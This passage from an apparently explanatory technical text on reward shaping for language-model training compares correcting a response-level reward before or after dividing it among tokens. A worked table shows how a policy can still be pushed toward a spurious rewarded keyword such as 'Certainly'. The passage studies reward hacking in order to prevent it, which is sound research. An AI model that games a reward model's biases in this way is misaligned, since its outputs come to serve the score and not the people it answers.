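A developer who uses token rewards can correct the response-level score before dividing it among the tokens, or divide it first and then correct the token rewards. For a fixed penalty per token, the order often makes no difference. Each token loses the same amount either way if the score is split evenly or by differences between partial scores. The order does matter if the score is split in proportion to attention. In the bridge example, the closing line received 80 per cent of the attention but made up a third of the response. If the length penalty totals 0.6 points, correcting first subtracts 0.48 points from the closing line, while correcting afterwards subtracts 0.2.

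The order matters more for a keyword. The earlier two-choice example gave 1 point for a good answer and 0.5 for the keyword. The table shows how strongly training would push the policy towards the keyword in that example, with hindsight shares of 90 per cent with the keyword and 30 per cent without it. The figures follow from the example, not from a published source.

| Procedure | Keyword's gain |
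|---|---|
| Response-level reward, no correction | 0.50 |
| Exact split, corrected before or after | 0 |
| Remove the bonus from the score, then apply the 90 and 30 per cent shares | 0.30 |
| Apply those shares, then delete the keyword's reward | −0.15 |

Correcting the score first leaves the keyword with a gain of 0.30, even though it no longer adds to the score. This happens because the shares still come from the uncorrected reward model, which assigns the keyword some of the answer's reward. Deleting the keyword's reward afterwards also removes most of the reward for the good answer, whose total falls to 0.15 points when the keyword is present, compared with 1 point without it. It is safer to correct the reward model and then recompute the shares from it. If the shares no longer depend on the keyword, its gain falls to zero.

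Fu and colleagues' method keeps a response's total reward below 1, and dividing that total among the tokens preserves the limit. Applying the same function to each token's reward instead would let a 500-token response earn up to 500 points, and every extra token would add to the total.

No published experiment appears to have tried the same correction in both orders. Zheng and colleagues corrected step scores directly, and Yang and colleagues leave process rewards to future work. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) describes a safeguard used alongside the division, which gives tokens with larger weights a proportionally stricter KL penalty on the grounds that a policy is most likely to over-optimise them. The penalty could slow the spread of a heavily weighted "Certainly", but it would restrain an equally weighted "Canberra" just as much.
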